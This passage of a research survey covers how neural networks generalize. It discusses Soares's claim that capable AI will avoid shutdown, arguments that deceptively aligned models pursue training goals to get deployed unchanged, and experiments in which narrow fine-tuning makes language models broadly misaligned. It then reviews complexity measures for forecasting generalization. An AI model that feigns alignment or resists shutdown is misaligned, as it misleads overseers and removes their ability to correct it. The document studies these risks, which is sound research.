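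Soares therefore expects capabilities to generalize further than alignment. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans did not adopt this aim once they could reason about it, and they invented condoms. Similarly, an AI system might learn in training to accept being shut down. Soares predicts that it will start to avoid shutdown once its abilities extend far beyond its training, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

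A description-length calculation supports part of this. An accurate way of reasoning saves bits in every domain where the system uses it, so the savings soon exceed the length of even a long description. A correct goal saves bits over a proxy only in situations where the two lead to different actions, and training may contain few of those.

The CoinRun agent fits the claim, since its skills transferred and its goal did not. But placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels was enough to change the outcome. Capabilities also often fail outside training, as when transformers fail on sums longer than those they were trained on. So the claim does not hold for current networks in general. Soares makes it about much more capable systems, and he says that current systems' success on moral questions would be little evidence against it. He acknowledges that this makes the claim inconvenient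 to test in advance.

In one reply published with the essay, the respondent asks why a system should learn to pursue goals coherently as early as it learns to do science. Another reply is that evolution selected behavior directly, while an AI system can learn a model of the world, a reward function and a plan separately. This separation should help its goals generalize, but not enough to solve the problem. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* also describes the opposite claim, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems.

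### Deceptive goals

A model is deceptively aligned if it pursues the training objective only as a means to some other goal. For example, it might behave well so that developers deploy it unchanged. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger says that researchers don't understand the biases of machine learning well, so he considers two scenarios.

In one scenario, the result depends strongly on the course of training. If a model first learns a proxy such as "collect coins in this run", a small change might be enough to turn it into "collect coins in all future runs". The new goal would give the model a reason to score well in training, so gradient descent would do little to change that goal further. In the other scenario, the course of training matters little, and the outcome depends on which model is simplest and fastest.

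The simplicity argument applies to the second scenario. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to do well in training, so a deceptive model can have a goal that takes very few bits to specify. An aligned model needs the intended goal, which may take more bits. But a deceptive model also has to know the training objective to pursue it. If it stores that objective as well as its own goal, it saves no bits. It could instead work out the objective from its general knowledge whenever it needs it, which would take fewer bits but more computation.

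*Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of the talk, accordingly describes deceptive models as simpler but slower than aligned ones. It adds that favoring faster models is probably not a practical remedy, because they would not perform well enough to compete. Together with the 2019 arguments, this means that a penalty on complexity should favor deceptive models, while a penalty on slowness should favor aligned ones.

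| Penalty on | Learned optimizers | Proxy goals | Deceptive goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Favors them | Favors them | Favors them |
| Running time | Disfavors them | Favors them | Disfavors them |

These are informal expectations, and researchers have not measured any of them in a trained network.

Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), finds the simplicity argument weak, partly because a simpler goal seems to save very little. A small saving could still matter. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, a model that is 10 bits shorter is about 1,000 times more probable. But changing the description language can change a length by hundreds of bits, so we can't tell from a description in English which of two goals is 10 bits shorter for a network.

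Carlsmith gives more weight to a counting argument. Many goals would lead a model to seek high reward as a means to something else, especially power, but few would lead it to behave well for its own sake. If so, most models that score well in training would be deceptive.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that large networks never generalize. Yet the networks of Mingard and colleagues could learn simple functions well, even though almost every function that fit their training data was useless on other inputs. A count of possible goals is therefore poor evidence unless it accounts for how likely training is to reach each one. Deceptive goals may still be likely, because the preference for simplicity that helps networks generalize also leads them to shortcuts.

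### Emergent misalignment

These arguments concern goals that nobody has measured in bits. Experiments on emergent misalignment allow a more direct comparison. Jan Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Experts failed to predict this in a survey registered before the results were known. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why training leads to a broadly misaligned model when a narrow change would also fit the data.

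The researchers fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice from other fields to the training data did not confine the misalignment to medical questions. The model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad advice, and with a smaller share it learned neither medical nor general misalignment well.

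A narrow solution existed, but the researchers had to force training toward it. On questions outside medicine, they penalized the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, which measures how much their predicted probabilities differ. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. If the penalty was too weak, the model could look equally narrow, but scaling up the fine-tuned weights revealed the broad misalignment.

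The researchers then compared the narrow and general solutions in three setups. One added a single vector to the model's internal activity, and the others trained small sets of extra weights while the original weights stayed fixed. They made three tests:

- They scaled each solution up and down and measured its loss on the medical data. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller weight norm.
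- They added random noise to each solution. The loss of the narrow one rose faster.
- They started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The model became broadly misaligned again.

Surprisingly, the general solution fits the medical data better. This may be because a narrow model has to recognize medical questions and occasionally fails. Suppose the general model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.5, so encoding the answer takes 1 bit. The narrow model gives it 0.6 in 95% of cases but only 0.001 in the rest, which takes 1.2 bits on average. A few failures can outweigh better predictions elsewhere. However, language models usually recognize medical questions easily, and the researchers have not tested this explanation.

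The general solution has both a lower loss and a smaller norm, so the experiment can't distinguish a preference for small weights from ordinary minimization of the loss. The norm also measures only the change from the original model, which had already learned a great deal about harmful behavior in pretraining. Soligo and colleagues found that the direction for general misalignment affected the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow direction did. A broad change in behavior may require only a small change in the weights because the model already learned most of what it needs in pretraining.

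The general solution changed the model's outputs more than the narrow solution did, with about twice the KL divergence from the original model, even on medical questions. A preference for small changes in behavior would therefore have favored the narrow solution, even though a preference for small weights favored the general one.

In both modular addition and this case, the solution with the smaller norm was more general, but it was the intended rule only in modular addition. The medical examples did not show how far the bad advice should extend, and the broader pattern was easier for this model to implement.

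### Studies that qualify the effect

Later studies reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depends on more than the harmful content of the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), models with a lower loss on the fine-tuning data usually gave more misaligned answers to other questions. Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, and none produced a clearly better-aligned model at the same or lower loss. This agrees with the finding that the narrow solution fits less well, although they tested the schedules on only one model and one dataset.

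Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions on a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from further training weakening the model's earlier safety training, which could happen without a simple general solution for harmful behavior.

The form of the data matters too. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, which then resisted further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, harmful training could misalign the model again, so the lasting protection apparently came from the difference in length. Most of these tests used a single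 model and dataset, and they cast more doubt on claims about quick realignment than on the original effect.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of training examples but kept their content, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% when the training examples were in code. How hard a general solution is to learn thus seems to depend on how closely the training examples resemble the questions people later ask.

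Li and colleagues also questioned whether different harmful datasets lead to the same solution. Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different data shared one internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed that the directions were very similar in models trained on medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77, where 1 means the same direction). Between medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04, so the directions were unrelated. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%.

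The misalignment was also uneven. Li and colleagues used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test questions was from the training data. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful on questions farther from that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The same models showed no consistent pattern of this kind when they were simply prompted to be evil.

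The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because the researchers averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the network layer that worked best. The automated judge's scores also agreed only moderately with human ratings. Still, the pattern appeared in every combination and across many layers. A broadly misaligned model can therefore answer distant questions almost normally, and a test of only those questions would miss the problem.

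## Whether complexity measurements can forecast generalization failures

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by questioning models after training. If compression pressure determines which solution a network learns, researchers might be able to predict failures from the network's complexity before anyone has found the inputs that cause them. Most tests of this idea use grokking, where researchers already know the right rule and can check the outcome.

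### Compressed size

The simplest measurement is the size of the file that holds a network's weights, after compression. On its own it works badly, because the weights start at random values, training adds more randomness, and no program can compress noise. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, found that the compressed size of small transformers stayed almost flat while the networks memorized their training examples and then learned the rule. They therefore removed the detail that a network could do without:

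1. Replace each weight matrix with one of lower rank, if that saves space.
2. Round the remaining numbers to multiples of a fixed step.
3. Check that the training loss has changed by less than a set tolerance. If so, compress the result with a standard program.
4. Try other ranks and step sizes, and keep the smallest file.

This compressed the networks 30 to 40 times better than the direct method. Each estimate takes many rounds of rounding, testing and compressing, which is manageable for networks with one or two layers.

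The researchers applied the method to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. In networks trained with regularization, complexity rose during memorization and fell as accuracy on new examples improved. Without regularization, it stayed high and the networks did not generalize. They might have generalized with longer training, since Power and colleagues' division network eventually did so without weight decay.

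Weight decay only partly limits how much information a network's weights can hold. A weight that can take values across a range λ in steps of δ holds log₂(λ/δ) bits, or about 6.6 bits for a range of 1 and steps of 0.01. Halving the range saves one bit, and so does doubling the step. Weight decay limits the range but not the step, so DeMoss and colleagues also added random noise to the weights during training, which keeps the network from relying on very small differences in their values, and penalized high-rank weight matrices. The resulting networks were more compressible than those trained with weight decay alone, which supports Abudy and colleagues' objection that small weights can still hold a lot of information.

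Whether complexity appears to fall depends on how well the network is compressed. Rounding without the low-rank step gave estimates about twice as large and did not show the fall in networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, used a different estimate on a 48-layer transformer. They sorted each layer's weights into four equal groups by value and scored the patterns the groups formed, so that shrinking all the weights could not lower the score. The score still dropped sharply as the network began to generalize.

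In principle, a small compressed size guarantees good performance on new examples from the same source. Leaving out minor terms, the guarantee that DeMoss and colleagues used is

test error ≤ training error + √(K / 2n)

where K is the network's complexity in bits and n the number of training examples. Their addition networks trained on about 2,554 sums, so the bound falls below 100% only if K is less than about 5,100 bits. A program for the rule would fit into that space several times over, but none of the trained networks came below the limit. The guarantee was therefore empty even for networks that got every sum right.

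### Tolerance to rounding and the local learning coefficient

Tolerance to quantization, the rounding of weights to a few allowed values, takes less compute to measure. Researchers reduce the number of allowed values until the loss rises by a set amount. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used a theorem about description length to connect this tolerance to the local learning coefficient (LLC).

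According to the theorem, one code that sends a model first and then the data exceeds the shortest possible average length by about λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of data points. If λ is 100 and n is a million, the excess is about 2,000 bits, and doubling the data adds 100 more. The code gives short descriptions to whatever the architecture can produce with a large share of its weight settings. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that the architecture can match their distribution exactly. The proof does not show that training finds a network with a low coefficient.

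A less formal argument extends this to rounding. A solution with a low LLC sits in a large region of weights with almost the same loss, so coarse rounding is likely to stay inside that region. Urdshals and colleagues tested this prediction on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. They recorded how many possible values per weight each checkpoint needed to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Within each model, a linear fit to the LLC explained at least 98% of the variation in this number, although they left some checkpoints out of the fits.

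The fit is weaker evidence than it looks because the LLC and the number of values needed both rose steadily during training. Any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate, and plotting the number of values against the training step gave similar curves. A harder test would compare models with the same loss and training time but different LLCs. Other forms of compression matched the LLC less closely. Tolerance to low-rank approximation mostly followed it but leveled off in the largest model. Removing random attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare with the LLC, even after 1,000 steps of retraining.

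The absolute values also look wrong. The estimated LLCs were in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights. If they were right, the rounding argument would imply that a model with a billion weights could use less than a millionth of a bit per weight. Urdshals and colleagues call the values unrealistic and warn that they depend on the estimation method's settings, so only changes within one model mean much. A single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end data-center chip, whereas a rounding test requires only measuring the loss a few times.

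In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained small networks whose neurons square their inputs on modular addition, using 100 random seeds. The LLC rose at first, then fell as accuracy on new sums rose and training accuracy stayed the same. They estimated the LLC from training data alone, so it contained information about generalization that training accuracy did not. But the Pythia models improved while their LLC mostly kept rising, so a rising LLC can accompany either memorization or useful learning.

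### Predicting when a network will generalize

The group that proposed the delay law for grokking also tried to predict the moment of generalization from inside the network. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how widely a network's activity spreads just before its output layer. They split the variation in this activity into d independent directions and calculated

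H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log d

where pₖ is direction k's share of the variation. This normalized spectral entropy is 1 if the variation spreads evenly over all directions and 0 if a single direction contains all of it. With 128 directions, as in their transformers, an even spread over 19 gives about 0.61. Calculating H every 200 steps added less than 1% to the training time.

In ten runs on addition modulo 97, H started near 0.78 and fell while accuracy on new sums stayed low. The networks generalized at step 14,360 on average. In every run, H dropped noticeably before the network generalized, on average 1,020 steps earlier. On composing permutations, H dropped before generalization in only five of ten runs by the same criterion.

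H averaged 0.609 when the networks generalized, with individual values ranging from 0.584 to 0.654. Some networks therefore generalized while H was still above 0.609, although Truong and colleagues describe that value as a threshold that H crosses before every network generalizes.

Their formula for the remaining time is

steps left ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

At H = 0.70, the formula predicts about 4,700 more steps before the network generalizes. It explained 54% of the variation in the remaining time, and its 95% range was about 6,000 steps either way, so the network might generalize immediately or take more than 10,000 steps.

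The researchers also report average errors of 3% to 4%, but those apply to forecasts made one step before generalization. By then, simply predicting that generalization is happening now would be more accurate. Even if one step means a full measurement interval of 200 steps, that prediction would be off by only about 1.4% on average. The reported warning time of 12,370 steps starts when a forecast first came within 20% of the step at which generalization actually happened, which nobody could have recognized at the time.

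The formula also assumes that the network will eventually generalize. In a feedforward network trained on addition modulo 41, H fell from 0.76 to 0.15, yet accuracy on new sums stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Truong and colleagues suspect the architecture is the cause. But *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* reports that feedforward networks do grok on modular arithmetic, so the training settings may be responsible. Across 384 combinations of settings, a different formula explained 73% of the variation in when networks generalized. It uses only network width, amount of data, learning rate and weight decay, so it requires no measurements inside the network. Doubling the data sped up generalization about four times, while doubling the width sped it up only 1.2 times.

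To test whether falling entropy helps cause generalization, Truong and colleagues kept entropy from falling normally by replacing 10% of every example's internal activity at each step with activity from another example. This delayed generalization by about 5,000 steps (p = 0.044). When they also rescaled the weights to match the usual norm, the delay grew to about 8,300 steps, and two of 30 networks did not generalize within 50,000 steps. The weight norm therefore does not explain the delay. But mixing in another example's activity also gives the output layer misleading information, which could slow learning regardless of entropy. The researchers acknowledge that they did not rule out such side effects.

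A measure based on the rule itself separated the two kinds of network more clearly. The main directions of activity in the transformers came to correlate with the waves of the rotation algorithm, averaging about 0.6 when the transformers generalized. The correlation never rose above about 0.05 in the feedforward network. Researchers could make this comparison only because they already knew what the general solution looks like.

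### What a single number leaves out

"Copy the first input" and "copy the second input" are equally simple programs, so a complexity measurement gives them the same score, even though their outputs differ whenever the inputs do. A shortcut may even take fewer bits than the true rule and so score as simpler. In modular addition, a fall in complexity is a good sign because researchers know that the simpler solution is the rule.

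The LLC can also differ between networks that have learned the same rule. For the networks of Cullen and colleagues, theory gives a typical LLC of K(3p − 1)/2 after generalization, where K is the number of hidden neurons and p is the modulus. With a modulus of 53, that is 40,448 for 512 neurons and 80,896 for 1,024. The measured LLC also grew in proportion to the number of neurons, although networks of every width generalized, so no fixed LLC value can separate memorization from a learned rule.

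Even with a fixed architecture, small changes in training can alter a complexity score enormously. In *Position*, a paper on the fragility of such measures, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained a standard image network on pictures of clothing and tracked its path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output. On small training sets, the norm was about 100,000 with one optimizer and about 0.1 with another at the same learning rate. Reducing the second optimizer's learning rate to a tenth raised the norm above 100,000. The error on new images barely changed.

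Zhang and Louis had more success with a measure based on how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training data. It correctly ranked three image datasets by difficulty. However, it does not account for how the network is trained, so it cannot detect a shortcut that networks learn under one training method but not another.

Lower complexity can also predict worse generalization. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained image networks on ten classes and then tested how well their internal features distinguished other classes. Networks that represented each class in fewer dimensions did worse on the new classes, even when their accuracy on the original ten was similar. A network can discard details that the original task does not need but that a new task may depend on. Ordinary test accuracy was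 the best predictor of performance on blurred or otherwise corrupted images of the original classes.

Chou and colleagues then used the pattern to choose between older and newer versions of 14 public image models. Using their measures, they picked the version that did better on a new dataset in 92 of 126 comparisons. Choosing the version with the higher original accuracy was right much less often, but always choosing the older version would have been right in 85. For the largest model, the measures were right on only one of nine datasets. The researchers link low dimensionality to shortcuts but did not identify which features the networks used.

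Comparing parts of a network can reveal more than measuring its total complexity. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) extracted the circuit that an image network uses for each class in different styles, such as photographs and sketches. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Across 48 networks, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on new styles, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard measures of internal activity.

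The researchers also prove that the ranking becomes reliable as the number of sampled styles grows, but the proof assumes that more accurate networks have higher scores, which only experiments support. The method can show which classes have unstable circuits, which is more useful than a total score. But a shortcut that works in every available style would also produce stable circuits. The same problem affects the proposal by Li and colleagues to monitor generalization in language models by checking whether different passages take increasingly similar routes through the network.

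### What a forecast needs

A useful forecast says which inputs a network will get wrong. Long addition shows what that takes:

- **Candidate solutions.** One program follows a carry across the whole number. A shorter one looks only five columns to the right.
- **Their costs.** Suppose that following every carry takes 100 more bits in this kind of network.
- **The data that separate them.** In random sums, the five columns to the right of a digit all add up to 9 about once in 100,000 digits. The shorter program then has to guess whether a carry arrives, which costs one bit. The longer program therefore pays off only after about 10 million digits.
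- **A test where they disagree.** The test uses sums in which carries pass through more than five columns.

The forecast is that a network trained on a million digits will fail this test and one trained on 100 million will pass. It would be wrong if the first network passed or the second failed.

The hardest part is estimating the complexity of each candidate solution, and complexity measurements could help. Researchers could train one network that can only use the shortcut and another that can only use the rule, then compare their compressed sizes or local learning coefficients. Marty and colleagues already did something similar with prequential coding. But even if the comparison is accurate, the forecast fails if the candidates don't include the solution the network finds.

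### Which forecasts met this standard

The table compares forecasts by whether they named competing solutions and tested them on inputs that separate them.

| Forecast | Candidates and their costs | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a learned rule (Varma and colleagues) | Memorizing and generalizing circuits, by weight norm | Sums removed from training | Loss occurred below a critical dataset size |
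| Switches between features (Marty and colleagues) | Color, shape and watermark, in bits | Images with one feature shuffled | Predicted and observed switches correlated at 0.976 |
| Switch to memorization (Wurgaft and colleagues) | Two ideal predictors, by compressed size | Tasks from training only | Accurate for most conditions left out of the fit |
| Longer inputs (Zhou and colleagues) | Short programs written by hand | Inputs longer than in training | Mostly as predicted |
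| Time of generalization (Truong and colleagues) | None | New sums | Within about 6,000 steps |
| Transfer to new classes (Chou and colleagues) | None | New image datasets | Right in 92 of 126 comparisons |

Marty and colleagues came closest to meeting every requirement, because they estimated each feature's complexity separately and predicted how much data each switch between features would take. But they had added the competing features to the images themselves, so they knew which features to measure. Forecasting is much harder when ordinary data contains an unknown shortcut.

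Varma and colleagues predicted the loss of a learned rule before anyone had reported it, but they did not predict the critical dataset size. Zhou and colleagues could not calculate in advance how varied the training data had to be. Wurgaft and colleagues did not test their model on new tasks, where the two predictors differ most.

The studies of compressed size and the LLC described what happened during training and did not predict failures on particular inputs. The inductive-bias probe compares a network with a named rule, but it diagnoses the network after training.

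The surveyed experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues later made the kinds of complexity measurements that a forecast needs, for both the broad and the narrow solution, but they already knew that fine-tuning on narrow data could produce a broadly misaligned model.
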